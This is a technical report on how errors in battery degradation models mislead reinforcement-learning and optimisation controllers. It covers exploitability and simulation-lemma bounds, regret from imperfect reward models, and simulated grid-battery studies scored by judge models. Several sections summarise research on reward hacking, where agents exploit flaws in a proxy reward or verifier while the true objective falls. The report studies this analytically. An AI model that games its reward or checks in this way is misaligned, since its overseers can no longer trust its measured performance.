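The positive result for finite policy sets also fails for transition models. The paper gives a counterexample with two states, two actions and three policies. Whatever the transition probabilities, one policy earns the full reward at every step, another earns nothing, and the third falls in between. All transition models therefore rank the policies the same way, so no agent can exploit a wrong model, but there is also no safe model that ranks them differently from the true one. The paper leaves open when such a model does exist.

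### A degradation model as a cost and as a forecast

An error in a degradation model can be a reward error or a transition error, depending on where the designer puts the model. *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost* (2021) includes the cost of battery wear in the reward. The cost of a cycle depends on where earlier charging and discharging began, so the paper adds those starting points to the agent's state. An error in the wear formula is therefore a reward error.

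Holtorf and Shin instead include only market revenue in the reward and put wear in the equations that predict the battery's condition. Each action shortens the battery's life, so the agent loses revenue it would have earned later. In this setup, an error in the wear model is a transition error, as in the example with two schedules.

*Proximal Gradient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) includes a battery problem that uses the same degradation function to reduce the battery's capacity after each action and to penalize that loss in the reward. If the function understates wear, the penalty is too small and the predicted capacity is too high. Both errors make heavy use look better than it is.

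### The safe horizon

Under the theorems so far, any reversal in the ranking of two policies counts as a failure, however small the difference in value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a tolerance, ε. Two transition models are ε-exploitable only if there are two policies such that the first is better by more than ε under one model and the second is better by more than ε under the other.

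The result assumes that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The model error, δ, is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, taking the worst case over all states and actions. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. It is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The models cannot be ε-exploitable if the effective horizon is no longer than

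H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the square root is 20 and the safe horizon is 11 steps. To prove that no better general formula is possible, the paper describes a machine that earns 1 per step until it fails and nothing afterwards. One action is safe and the other carries a 1% risk of failure at each step, but the model swaps them. Over an effective horizon of 11, always taking the safe action is worth 11 and always taking the risky one is worth 10, so the reversal makes a difference of exactly 1.

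The battery figures here are this report's calculations from the paper's formula, since the paper does not discuss batteries. One decision a day for ten years is 3,650 decisions. If the tolerance is 1, which is the maximum reward for one day, the model error must be below about 7.5 in 100 million. If the tolerance is 1% of the maximum value, the error must still be below about 2.8 in a million.

To see how demanding this is, suppose a battery's state of health falls in whole percentage points, from 100% to 80% over the ten years. The chance of losing a point on an average day is then about 0.55%. To keep the model error below 2.8 in a million, the model's estimate of this chance must be within about 0.05% of the true value. The better of the two ageing models that Reniers and colleagues tested was wrong by 5.6% of initial capacity on average, which is more than a quarter of the capacity a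 battery loses before the end of its life.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved the bound behind the safe horizon, and their version also covers reward errors. If h is the effective horizon and r is the largest error in the reward for one step, a policy's estimated value can be wrong by at most

h − (1 − r) × h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

If the transition model is exact, reward errors add up over the steps, and the error in value is at most r × h, where r is the reward error per step and h is the number of steps. An error of 1% of the maximum reward per step therefore gives an error of at most 1% of the maximum value. Transition errors compound, because a wrong prediction affects every later step. The table compares the two, with values calculated from the formula.

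| Effective horizon (days) | Largest value error from a 1% reward error | Largest value error from a 1% transition error | Transition error allowed for a tolerance of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% | 0.01% |
| 365 | 1% | 78% | 0.003% |
| 3,650 | 1% | 97% | 0.0003% |

(The value errors and the tolerance are percentages of the maximum value.)

Lobel and Parr also show that an agent that plans with a wrong model loses at most twice the value error. If a battery's wear cost is off by at most 1% of the maximum daily reward, and everything else is right, the agent loses at most 2% of the maximum value. This bound does not make a wear cost the safer design, because setting the cost still requires an estimate of future income.

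For a 1% transition error over 3,650 days, the older, much looser bound allowed a value error about 36 times the most the battery could earn. Its proof allows for another 1% of the probability to be misplaced at every step, so the total can exceed 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap, and this overlap cannot fall below zero.

Even the tight bound is pessimistic for batteries. If the estimated chance of losing a percentage point of capacity is wrong by 20%, the model error is about 0.0011, and the bound allows reversals worth up to 80% of the maximum value. In the depth-of-cycle example, underestimating wear by 20% cost 6.25% of the best profit. The two cases are not identical, but the gap exists mainly because the bound allows for a single bad step that ends all future income. A battery that loses one percentage point early loses only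 about a twentieth of its life. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the bound was also loose for two exploitable pairs of models with an effective horizon of 10. It allowed reversals of 8.79 and 8.52, but the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35.

The definition of model error also treats a near miss like any other miss. Suppose a model predicts that the state of health will be exactly 89.99% tomorrow, and it is 89.98%. All the predicted probability is on the wrong state, so the model error is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε steps. The formula therefore gives useful numbers only for coarse states or for models that predict a spread of outcomes. Lobel and Parr mention related work on transition models that respond smoothly to changes, which would suit a battery better.

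### Why a low test error does not ensure low regret

These bounds depend on the largest error anywhere. Engineers usually report the average error on test data, which is much less informative about regret.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues explain why the obvious ways of comparing two rewards fail. A small numerical difference proves little, because it depends on the units. If rewards are measured in millions of euros, a reward and its negative may differ by almost nothing, although they rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. A good test score guarantees accuracy only on data similar to the test data, and the agent may reach situations that the test data doesn't cover.

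Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put a number on this problem. In their setting, a language model produces several answers to a question, and an algorithm chooses one with the help of an imperfect reward model. They measure the reward model's average squared error on the answers that the language model normally gives. They also define a coverage number, C, which is large when the best answers are rare. If the best policy always gives an answer that the language model gives 1% of the time, C is 100. They prove that for any algorithm, there are cases in which the regret is at least

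¼ × √(C × average squared error)

When C is 100 and the root-mean-square error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the regret can be at least 0.25. This is because an answer that makes up 1% of the data can have an error of 1 and still add only 0.01 to the average squared error. The result applies to any method of choosing, so a better algorithm cannot remove the problem without better data.

The setting resembles a planner that scores possible schedules with a wear model and picks one. If the best schedule makes up 1% of the ageing data, the model can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about that schedule. If the data don't include that schedule, as they didn't include full cycles when the laboratory tested the example battery only to half depth, the average error puts no limit on the regret.

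Experiments with language models show a similar gap. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared the accuracy of reward models on a standard test with the regret of the policies trained on them. The two were related, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different regret. The relationship was weaker with reinforcement learning than with a simpler method that picks the highest-scoring of several answers.

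Lambert and colleagues showed that a transition model can predict just as accurately and still lead its controller to earn much less reward. They took a neural network that predicted the motion of a pole balanced on a cart, and searched for changes to its last layer, which held about 1% of the parameters, that would lower the reward without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while accuracy on validation data slightly improved. Ordinary training does not search for such changes, so the experiment does not show how often they occur. The researchers also compared 1,000 normally trained models on data from the whole range of states, and saw no clear relationship between accuracy and reward.

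Skalse, Motwani and colleagues define a better measure of the distance between two rewards. They remove all differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, bring both rewards to the same scale, and then measure how far apart they are. They prove that worst-case regret is low if and only if this distance is small. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one version of their measure had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier measures.

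The measure can only compare rewards that a computer can evaluate, so it can show how far a simple battery degradation model is from a detailed judge model, but not how far either is from a real cell. Its estimates can also be poor in continuous environments. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.9, although the true distance was zero. The estimates still put the other test rewards in the expected order.

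### From a misranked pair to a bad policy

A misranked pair does no harm unless the agent moves from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". They call their definition "arguably too strict" because it treats two different cases alike. A policy with a high proxy reward and a low true reward is dangerous, since training pushes the agent towards it. A complex policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward matters much less, because training would probably never have produced it.

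In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised proxy rewards with increasing strength in small simulated environments. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward eventually fell below its earlier peak. Almost all of the proxies must have been hackable, since they were not equivalent to the true reward. The percentage depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate for batteries. It also leaves out cases in which the true reward never fell but stayed well below the best possible.

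*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) narrows the definition of reward hacking by considering only the policies that an agent passes through during training. Its agent is a language model that receives a reward whenever a checking program accepts its answer. Reward hacking then occurs only if, between two points in training, the number of accepted answers rises while the number of correct ones falls. A growing share of wrong answers among the accepted ones is not enough, because the number of correct answers may be growing too. Likewise, a battery agent may earn more and more from wear that its model underprices while the operator's true profit is still rising.

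*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which reward hacking occurs if the best policy under a proxy correlated with the true reward earns less true reward than a reference policy. This is probably the most practical test for a battery operator, because the existing schedule can serve as the reference.

The original definition is of little use for choosing between degradation models because nearly all of them fail it. This includes the estimate in the depth-of-cycle example, whose slope was 10% too high at the best depth and which cost the operator 1% of the profit. An operator needs to know how much the errors can reduce the true reward, and the theorems on hackability and exploitability do not measure this.

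The theorems also assume a finite number of fully observable states. A battery's wear is continuous, and the agent sees only an estimate of it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves continuous and partially observed states to future work and notes that the two extensions are connected. A problem with hidden states can be rewritten as one in which the agent observes its own beliefs about those states, but these beliefs vary continuously. The negative results probably carry over, because a larger set of policies contains more pairs that a wrong model could misrank. The numerical bounds are less certain to carry over. Holtorf and Shin make their planning problem tractable by representing the battery's state as a grid of charge and health levels. A bound calculated on such a grid would cover errors in the predicted transitions between grid points, but not features of the real battery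 that the grid leaves out.

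## Simulated grid batteries optimised on one degradation model and judged by another

Researchers cannot run the same grid battery for fifteen years under six different policies to find out which earns the most, so they simulate the battery and use a judge model to calculate its wear. The outcome depends heavily on where that judge model comes from. In the depth-of-cycle example, a study that scored its agents with the wear estimate 6d would rank the agent that runs a full cycle every day above the one that stops at the best depth, although the first actually earns less. Simulating more days would not expose the mistake, because the same formula determines both the full-cycle agent's behaviour and its score.

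Six published simulations differ in how independent the scoring model is from the one the agent optimised. In three, the winning agent optimised the same formula that scored it. In two, the scoring model is a fuller version of the wear model in the reward, so the simulation can expose errors caused by simplification but not errors that both versions share. Only one study, on a Finnish reserve market, took its scoring model from a separate source, and it did not compare different wear models.

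### Counting cycles in a charge history

Most of these studies measure wear by rainflow counting, which engineers first used to assess metal fatigue. *Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle Aging Mechanisms in Pay for Performance Settings* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2017) describes the algorithm, which takes four successive turning points in the state of charge and compares the three swings between them. If the middle swing is no larger than either of its neighbours, the algorithm counts it as a full cycle, deletes its two end points and joins the remaining points. Each swing left at the end counts as a half cycle.

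Suppose a battery charges from 10% to 60%, discharges to 40%, charges again to 90% and then discharges to 10%. The first three swings are 50, 20 and 50 percentage points, so the algorithm removes the middle one as a full cycle of depth 20%. That leaves a charge from 10% to 90% and a discharge back to 10%, which form a cycle of depth 80%. A simpler count that started afresh at every reversal would record two 50-point charges and miss the 80-point charge.

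A stress function then converts each cycle's depth into a share of the battery's life. This paper's function is 0.000524 × depth^2.03. By this formula, the 80% cycle uses up about 1/3,000 of the battery's life and the 20% cycle about 1/50,000. The whole history moves as much charge as one full equivalent cycle. Five 20% cycles would move the same amount but do less than a third of the damage.

A flat cost per unit of throughput does not reflect this difference. The paper calculates such a cost in the usual way, dividing the price of the cells by the energy they can handle in 3,000 cycles at 80% depth, which gives $62.50 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Under the stress function, the average cost is about $7 per MWh for cycles of 10% depth and $79 for full cycles. The flat cost is therefore far too high for shallow cycles and too low for the deepest. The paper also cites laboratory tests in which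 a lithium-ion cell with a nickel-manganese-cobalt electrode degraded ten times as much at nearly full depth as at 10% depth for the same throughput.

### When one formula both optimises and scores

*A Convex Cycle-based Degradation Model for Battery Energy Storage Planning and Operation* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2017) simulated a battery that could deliver 1 megawatt for 15 minutes in the frequency regulation market of PJM, a US grid operator. PJM pays batteries to follow a signal that changes every few seconds and charges a penalty for any mismatch, set at $150 per MWh in the simulation. The researchers optimised the battery's response under each of three wear costs, then scored all three responses by rainflow counting. The table gives the annual results.

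| Wear cost in the optimisation | Market income | Wear the optimiser expected | Wear by rainflow count | Net income | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $438,000 | $0 | $300,100 | $137,900 | 6 months |
| Linear | $438,000 | $207,200 | $300,100 | $137,900 | 6 months |
| Rainflow | $338,900 | $162,900 | $162,900 | $176,000 | 11.1 months |

The linear cost did not change the battery's behaviour. It was lower than the penalty, so the battery followed the signal completely, as it did when wear had no cost. But an operator relying on the linear cost would have expected to net $230,800, two-thirds more than the rainflow score.

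The "actual" degradation in the paper's table is calculated with the same rainflow formula that the winning optimiser used, so expected and actual wear agree exactly in the last row. The paper's main theorem is that rainflow cost is convex whenever the stress function is, which means that blending two charge histories never costs more than the average of the two. The optimiser can therefore find the best response under the formula. Apart from small numerical errors, it could not have lost, so only the size of its lead is informative.

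That lead also depends on the formula being right. The rainflow optimiser gave up $99,100 of market income to save $137,200 of wear. If real wear were 28% lower than the formula predicts for every pattern of use, the saving would about equal the lost income, and the linear optimiser would do equally well. An error of that size is plausible, because it is close to the largest gap that Geslin and colleagues found between constant-current and realistic cycling.

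In the pay-for-performance study, Shi and colleagues varied the penalty around the flat wear price of $62.50. With the linear model, the battery followed the signal fully at a penalty of $100 per MWh and stayed idle at $50, the all-or-nothing behaviour that linear costs produce. With the rainflow cost and a $50 penalty, the battery followed the signal within a narrow band of charge and earned $14.10 an hour, again by the optimiser's own estimate. Shallow cycles cost far less than the penalty under the stress function, so this result makes sense if the function is accurate for shallow cycles.

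The same paper derives a simple rule for real-time use. The battery follows the signal until the gap between its highest and lowest charge so far reaches a limit, then stops. The limit is the depth at which the extra wear from a deeper cycle equals the penalties it would avoid. The paper proves that this rule loses at most a fixed amount compared with a planner that knows the whole signal in advance, however long the battery runs. In nine simulated cases, the largest loss in each matched the theoretical bound and never exceeded $3.83. The proof treats the rainflow cost as the true cost, so it does not cover the loss from a wrong stress function.

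A correct formula can also lead to poor control if the controller plans only a short way ahead. The researchers gave a rival controller the rainflow cost and perfect knowledge of the next four minutes. Deep cycles take longer than that to form, so the controller underestimated their depth and used the battery too hard. At the usual penalties in PJM's market, which are below $50, the threshold rule cut costs by more than 30% and made the battery last three to four times as long as the rivals did.

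### Reinforcement learning with a cycle-based cost

*Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost* extends the comparison to trained agents. One agent's reward includes the rainflow cost, split across time steps. The other's includes a flat cost per unit of throughput, which the researchers repeatedly updated during training by dividing the rainflow damage of the latest charge history by its throughput. They trained both agents on seven days of Texas electricity prices and PJM signals and tested them on 60 other days.

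By the rainflow score, the cycle-based agent did better on 44 of the 60 days, and on 49 when the researchers doubled the cost of wear. It sometimes lost even though it was trained on this measure, which can happen because an agent that learns by trial does not find the exact optimum. On one of the days plotted in the paper, the flat-price agent made eight more sizeable cycles than the cycle-based agent, and many of them earned little profit.

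The paper also reports two measures that neither reward included. Stress from high charge levels was 23% lower for the cycle-based agent at the normal wear cost and 41% lower at the doubled one. Stress from high charging rates was 39% and 20% lower, respectively. These measures come closer to an independent check, although the charging-rate measure adds up depth over all cycles and so overlaps with the rainflow cost.

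The stress function shows how fragile such a score can be. It is a constant times e^(1.3 × depth), which stays above zero even at zero depth, so every cycle adds a fixed amount of degradation however shallow it is. By this function, one full cycle causes a third less degradation than four cycles of quarter depth, and the paper accordingly notes that one long cycle is typically preferable to several short ones. But the step-by-step reward starts each half cycle from zero, which removes the fixed amount, and the full cycle then counts as 74% more degradation than the four shallow ones. The fixed amount matters because an agent controls how many cycles it makes, whereas a constant amount per day would be harmless.

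Srinivasa and colleagues also use rainflow counting to score their agents, which divide a regulation signal among several batteries, but they train the agents with a penalty at each step that only approximates the full count. The study reports that the agents consistently reduced deep cycles and rainflow damage compared with simpler ways of dividing the signal. This is useful evidence that an immediate penalty that takes little compute can replace rainflow counting during training, but it doesn't show how well rainflow counting predicts wear in a real battery.

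### A separate judge for a Finnish agent

Finland's grid operator pays batteries to stand ready to correct small deviations in grid frequency. In *Bidding a Battery on Electricity Markets and Minimizing Battery Aging Costs*, Aaltonen, Sierla and colleagues (2022) trained agents to choose each hour whether to offer 0, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 megawatts of capacity. The agents' only inputs were the forecast price and the number of hours since the battery last rested. Their reward was market income minus penalties for being unavailable and a weighted ageing term. For every second, this term multiplies the size of the current by how far the battery is below full charge.

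The researchers then scored the agents with the battery model in Simulink, a widely used simulation program. They could not use that model in the reward because it updates the battery's age only once every half cycle, and the agents need a reward every hour. They trained the agents on 315 days from 2020 and tested them on another 35, using three learning algorithms with ten random starts each.

As the weight on ageing rose, both income and simulated ageing fell. For weights between 1.1 and 3.3, the results lay roughly along a straight line. Above 3.3, income dropped sharply and varied much more between random starts. None of the three algorithms was clearly best. The crude ageing term therefore reduced ageing as measured by a model the agent had never trained on. None of the 2017 comparisons could have shown this. The study did not test whether another ageing term would have produced more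 income for the same ageing.

The paper calls the Simulink model physics-based, but the ageing equations it prints are a cycle-life formula that uses depth of discharge, average currents and ambient temperature to calculate how many cycles the battery can survive. The simulation holds the temperature at 25 °C, although the model's inputs imply that battery life would fall from 20,000 full cycles to 950 at 45 °C. The equations also omit calendar ageing, which occurs even when the battery is at rest. This omission matters because the reward barely penalises current when the battery is nearly full, which is when calendar ageing tends to be fastest. The reward omits calendar ageing too, so the score cannot show its effect.

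Aaltonen and colleagues suggest that an operator who knows the cost of a full equivalent cycle could use these results to pick the most profitable weight. This is sensible, but the operator would then be using the Simulink model to choose the agent, and would need another model or a real battery to test it.

### Judges that disagree about depth

The inputs to the Simulink model give the battery a life of 20,000 full cycles or 40,000 quarter-depth cycles. The quarter-depth cycles add up to half as much throughput, so shallow cycling wears this battery out twice as fast per unit of throughput. The stress functions of Shi and colleagues imply instead that shallow cycling causes less wear. The table compares one full cycle with four quarter-depth cycles, which have equal throughput, under each formula.

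| Wear formula | Wear from one full cycle relative to four quarter-depth cycles |
|---|---|
| Flat price for throughput | 1.0 |
| Shi and colleagues, convex model | 1.5 |
| Shi and colleagues, pay-for-performance study | 4.2 |
| *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost*, formula as stated | 0.66 |
| The same paper, step-by-step reward | 1.7 |
| Aaltonen and colleagues, Simulink inputs | 0.5 |

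An agent that learned to break deep cycles into shallow ones would score very well under the pay-for-performance formula and poorly under the Simulink inputs. The ratios run from 0.5 to 4.2. Some of this spread may reflect real differences between cells, but an operator cannot determine from a simulation which ratio fits the battery on site. When policies differ mainly in cycle depth, which one ranks best could depend on the degradation model used to evaluate them.

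### Six ways to plan for ageing

The most detailed of these studies is by Xia and colleagues, a largely Oxford-based group, from September 2026. It simulates a 5 MW, 5 MWh battery in Great Britain using 2024 market data. The battery can trade electricity and offer six frequency response services, which are the high- and low-frequency versions of containment, moderation and regulation. A battery must be able to sustain these three types of service for 15, 30 and 60 minutes respectively. It absorbs energy in the high-frequency versions and supplies energy in the low-frequency ones.

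The planner has six versions. One ignores ageing and another allows at most two full cycles a day. The other four put a price on estimated capacity loss, using either a straight line or a piecewise-linear curve, and count either cycle ageing alone or both cycle and calendar ageing. SimSES, an open-source battery simulator, then runs each day's schedule and returns the resulting charge and state of health to the planner. The simulation stops at 80% state of health or after 20 years.

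| Treatment of ageing | Lifetime revenue (£m) | Years to 80% health | Health at the end | Revenue per year (£000) | Revenue per point of capacity lost (£000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 4.02 | 13.8 | 80.0% | 291 | 201 |
| Two cycles a day at most | 4.38 | 15.2 | 80.0% | 288 | 219 |
| Straight line, cycle only | 4.92 | over 20 | 80.5% | 246 | 252 |
| Straight line, cycle and calendar | 4.60 | over 20 | 82.4% | 230 | 261 |
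| Piecewise, cycle only | 4.76 | 16.6 | 80.0% | 287 | 238 |
| Piecewise, cycle and calendar | 5.32 | 18.7 | 80.0% | 285 | 266 |

The best planner earned 32% more over the battery's life than the one that ignored ageing, because its battery lasted almost five years longer. Annual figures derived from the paper's totals show that ignoring ageing earned only about 2% more a year. Most of the wear that the best planner avoided would evidently have added very little to earnings.

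The paper's text also reports a gain of 15.65% over "the best non-piecewise model", referring to the straight-line planner with both kinds of ageing, which earned £4.60 million. However, the paper's table shows that the straight-line planner with cycle ageing alone earned £4.92 million. The gain over that planner is about 8%.

That planner even beat the piecewise planner that modelled only cycle ageing, so a closer fit to the ageing curve did not always bring in more money. This is probably because two errors partly cancelled. Xia and colleagues find that the straight line overestimates the cost of heavy use, which may have compensated for the missing calendar ageing. The piecewise curve corrected that overestimate but still left out calendar ageing.

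### Why calendar ageing helped one planner and hurt another

Adding calendar ageing raised lifetime revenue by 11.8% in the piecewise planner and cut it by 6.5% in the straight-line one. Calendar ageing depends on the state of charge, so penalising it favours keeping the battery emptier. In the piecewise case, annual revenue fell by less than 1%, while the battery lasted two years longer.

The paper attributes the fall in the straight-line case to excessive caution. The straight-line model already discouraged use too strongly, and the added cost of calendar ageing discouraged it further. This explanation is probably right, but the 20-year cut-off also contributes a good deal. With cycle ageing alone, the straight-line battery reached year 20 with half a percentage point of usable capacity left. Adding calendar ageing to the planner saves nearly two more points, but the simulation ends before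 the battery can earn anything from them.

A rough correction is to let both batteries run until they reach 80% health, each earning the same revenue per point of capacity lost as before. The cycle-only planner would then earn £5.04 million and the one with both kinds of ageing £5.22 million. Including calendar ageing would raise revenue by 3.5% instead of lowering it by 6.5%, and the piecewise planner's lead over the straight-line one would shrink from 15.65% to about 2%. The correction assumes that the more cautious battery keeps trading for at least another two or three years. If the site or its equipment has a life of 20 years, unused capacity is a loss and the published ranking stands. Either way, the 6.5% fall is poor evidence that including calendar ageing is harmful.

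### What the planners chose to sell

All six planners preferred high-frequency services to low-frequency ones. In high-frequency services, the operator earns money for keeping the battery ready to absorb energy, and can then sell whatever it absorbs. Low-frequency services drain the battery, so the operator must buy energy to recharge it.

The straight-line planners differed most from the rest. In the first year, the cycle-only version committed about 66% of its capacity to high-frequency containment and the version with calendar ageing about 86%, compared with 27% for the best planner. Containment uses short bursts with little throughput, so it suits a planner that overestimates the cost of throughput. This left less capacity for the more lucrative electricity market, where the cycle-only planner earned £2.49 million over the battery's life, compared with £4.10 million for the best planner.

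Both straight-line shares later fell to about 25%. In the ageing model, capacity loss slows as it accumulates, so the same use does less damage to an older battery and the planners work it harder. Whether it is better to use the battery gently at first and harder later depends on the shape of the ageing curve. Xia and colleagues note that capacity loss tends to accelerate around 80% health. If a cell reached this point early, heavy use later would do a lot of damage.

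### How close the winner is to its judge

SimSES is a separate program and includes details that the planners leave out, such as cell voltage, rising resistance and varying losses in the power converter. However, it uses a published ageing model for one particular Sony lithium iron phosphate cell, and the piecewise curves are approximations of that same model. The straight lines approximate it more coarsely.

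The study therefore measures how much money an operator loses by simplifying a known ageing law. This matters because planners need formulas simple enough to solve every day, and ignoring the law altogether costs about 24% of the best planner's revenue. But the planner with the most faithful copy of the judge's ageing law had a built-in advantage. If the judge's law misrepresents the cell, all four priced planners share the error, and SimSES scores them as if the law were correct. A fairer test would add a judge fitted to other cells, or one with a different ageing mechanism, and check whether the ranking holds.

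The planners also had better information than an operator would. They received the exact state of health from SimSES, and the optimisation assumed perfect foresight of prices and frequency. Xia and colleagues report that Collath and colleagues, who developed the piecewise method, had earlier found a 30% gain in the German electricity market compared with ignoring ageing. The agreement is encouraging, but the models behind it are closely related.

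### Discount rates

The totals so far count a pound earned in year 18 the same as a pound earned today. Discounting at 5% a year cuts the best planner's lifetime revenue from £5.32 million to £3.48 million. At 10% the figure is £2.47 million, and at 15% it is £1.87 million. This planner remains the best of the six at each rate, but its lead narrows because much of its advantage comes from extra years at the end of the battery's life.

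At a discount rate of 15.4%, the piecewise planner with cycle ageing alone overtakes it. The two-cycle limit does so at 18%, and at 19.9% even the planner that ignores ageing does better. At 19.9%, a pound earned in 14 years is worth about 8 pence today, so there is little reason to preserve a battery for the late 2030s.

The discount rate in these crossovers affects only the scoring, not the policies being compared. Every priced planner values lost capacity at £150,000 per MWh, whether the owner discounts at zero or at 20%. With the same ageing curve, a planner whose wear price reflected a high discount rate would have used the battery more heavily from the start.

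## Correct wear, wrong price

Xia and colleagues gave their planners different wear models but the same price for lost capacity. In *Depreciation Cost is a Poor Proxy for Revenue Lost to Aging*, Kumtepeli, Hesse and colleagues (2024) gave an optimiser the same equations that aged their simulated battery, and varied only the price put on wear. The study is a useful control because an error in the degradation model cannot explain any of the lost revenue.

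### The usual price and the value of remaining life

Wear is usually priced at the battery's purchase cost divided by the capacity it can lose before the end of its life. If a battery costs $1,000 and can lose 20 percentage points, each point costs $50, so an agent that uses up 10 points is charged $500.

This method is still in use. *Optimal Day-Ahead Scheduling of Fast EV Charging Station With Multi-Stage Battery Degradation* (2026) applies the replacement cost as a constant price over the battery's whole life. *End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation via Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) also uses the replacement cost. It argues that this puts income and wear in the same monetary units, so "no relative weighting between arbitrage and aging need be tuned". But the price of wear can still be too high or too low even when it is in the same units as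 income.

The purchase cost is already spent and resting the battery does not recover it, so wear costs the owner only future income. *Dynamic Valuation of Battery Lifetime* (Xu, 2020) gives the example of a battery that can earn $200 today by going from 90% to 89.5% state of health. If it could earn $10,000 from tomorrow onwards at 90% but only $9,900 at 89.5%, the wear costs $100 and the trade is worth making.

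The next table shows a hypothetical battery that costs €1,000 and can lose 20 points. The last three columns give the agent's daily reward at three prices of wear.

| Use | Earnings a day | Points lost a day | Life (days) | Lifetime earnings | Reward at €50 a point | Reward at €250 | Reward at €600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | €0 | 0.002 | 10,000 | €0 | −€0.10 | −€0.50 | −€1.20 |
| One cycle a day | €1.00 | 0.004 | 5,000 | €5,000 | €0.80 | €0 | −€1.40 |
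| Two cycles a day | €1.20 | 0.006 | 3,333 | €4,000 | €0.90 | −€0.30 | −€2.40 |

At the usual price of €50, the agent overuses the battery and the owner loses €1,000 of lifetime earnings. At €600, the agent leaves the battery idle, and calendar ageing uses up its life while it earns nothing. Any price between €100 and €500 leads to the best schedule.

The usual price is right, however, if the owner will keep replacing the battery at the same cost, because wear then brings the next purchase closer. Over 10,000 days, one cycle a day uses two batteries and nets €8,000 after battery costs, while two cycles a day uses three and nets €9,000, so the agent is correct to run two. Even then, the relevant cost is the price of the next battery, which may be much lower than the price of the last. Xu notes that pack prices had fallen by more than 80% in ten years.

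The right price therefore depends partly on the owner's plans for the site, which no ageing test can measure. Kumtepeli and colleagues count the revenue from a single battery, so their results apply to an owner who will not replace it.

### What happened when only the price was wrong

The simulated battery earned all its revenue from trading electricity. The optimiser planned over a rolling seven-day window in 15-minute steps until the battery reached 80% state of health. Kumtepeli and colleagues multiplied the usual price by a range of factors and compared the lifetime revenues.

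Without discounting, revenue peaked when the price was about 6 times the usual one. At an interest rate of 5%, the best price was about 3 times the usual one. The study reports that profit can fall 30–50% below the best case when the price does not match the lost future revenue.

The figure of 6 should not be carried over to other batteries. The study used one year of market prices, turned negative prices into positive ones to keep the problem easy to solve, and assumed reliable price forecasts. These choices affect how much the battery can earn, and so what its remaining life is worth.

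### Why the best multiplier follows lifetime revenue

In both cases, the best multiplier was close to the battery's discounted lifetime revenue divided by its purchase cost. Kumtepeli and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis that their simulations support. The case without discounting has a short proof.

In the table, the best schedule earns €5,000 from 20 points of capacity, or €250 a point. If the price of wear is also €250, this schedule has a reward of exactly zero. Every other schedule earns less than €250 a point, so its reward is negative. The agent therefore picks the schedule that earns the most per point. Since the battery has a fixed number of points to use up, this schedule also has the highest lifetime earnings. The multiplier is then

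(lifetime revenue ÷ 20) ÷ (purchase cost ÷ 20) = lifetime revenue ÷ purchase cost

which is 5 in this example. The proof assumes that market conditions stay the same and that the battery's life ends through wear, not on a fixed date.

With discounting, the rule is only approximate, because the extra days gained by gentler use are worth less today. If daily revenue and wear are constant, the best fixed price is the discounted lifetime revenue per point multiplied by

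(x/2)² ÷ sinh²(x/2)

where x is the annual interest rate times the life in years, and sinh is the hyperbolic sine. For a 15-year life, this lowers the price by about 5% at 5% interest and by 17% at 10%. Kumtepeli and colleagues also found that the rule overshot somewhat at higher interest rates. They tentatively suggest dividing by one plus the interest rate, which gives the same 5% correction at 5% interest but a smaller one at 10%.

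The rule is circular, because the right price for wear depends on how much the battery will earn under the best policy, and the best policy depends on that price. In the example, repeated guesses find the right price. At €50 the agent runs two cycles a day, which earns €200 a point. At €200 it switches to one cycle a day, which earns €250 a point, and at €250 it still runs one cycle a day. A real owner cannot run the same battery through several lives, and would need electricity price forecasts many years ahead to simulate them.

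### Estimating the price from recent earnings

Kumtepeli and colleagues therefore tested a moving average. After each planning step, the program divides the revenue earned by the capacity lost. It then sets the price for the next step to the average of these ratios over a recent window, which was a year long in the main test. The program found a reasonable price within a week and earned €1,528.9 per kilowatt-hour of battery capacity, compared with €1,529.3 for the best fixed price.

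The result is impressive, but the test was easy. The method works only if recent revenue is a good guide to future revenue and ageing is slow and smooth, as the researchers stress. A new competitor could violate the first condition, and the faster fade that tends to begin near 80% state of health could violate the second.

Umenberger and Rasmussen (2026), in *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization*, found a further problem, which is that averaging ratios can set the price of battery life too low. In their example, an agent has 200 units of battery life to use over 2,000 rounds. Each unit used earns a random amount between 0 and 1, and the battery loses 0.01 units per round even at rest. The best price is about 0.87, but an average of ratios settles near 0.41 because rounds at rest enter the average as zeros and count as much as busy rounds, although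 they use very little life. At the lower price, the agent runs out of battery life early and earns 140.19, when the best possible total is 173.90.

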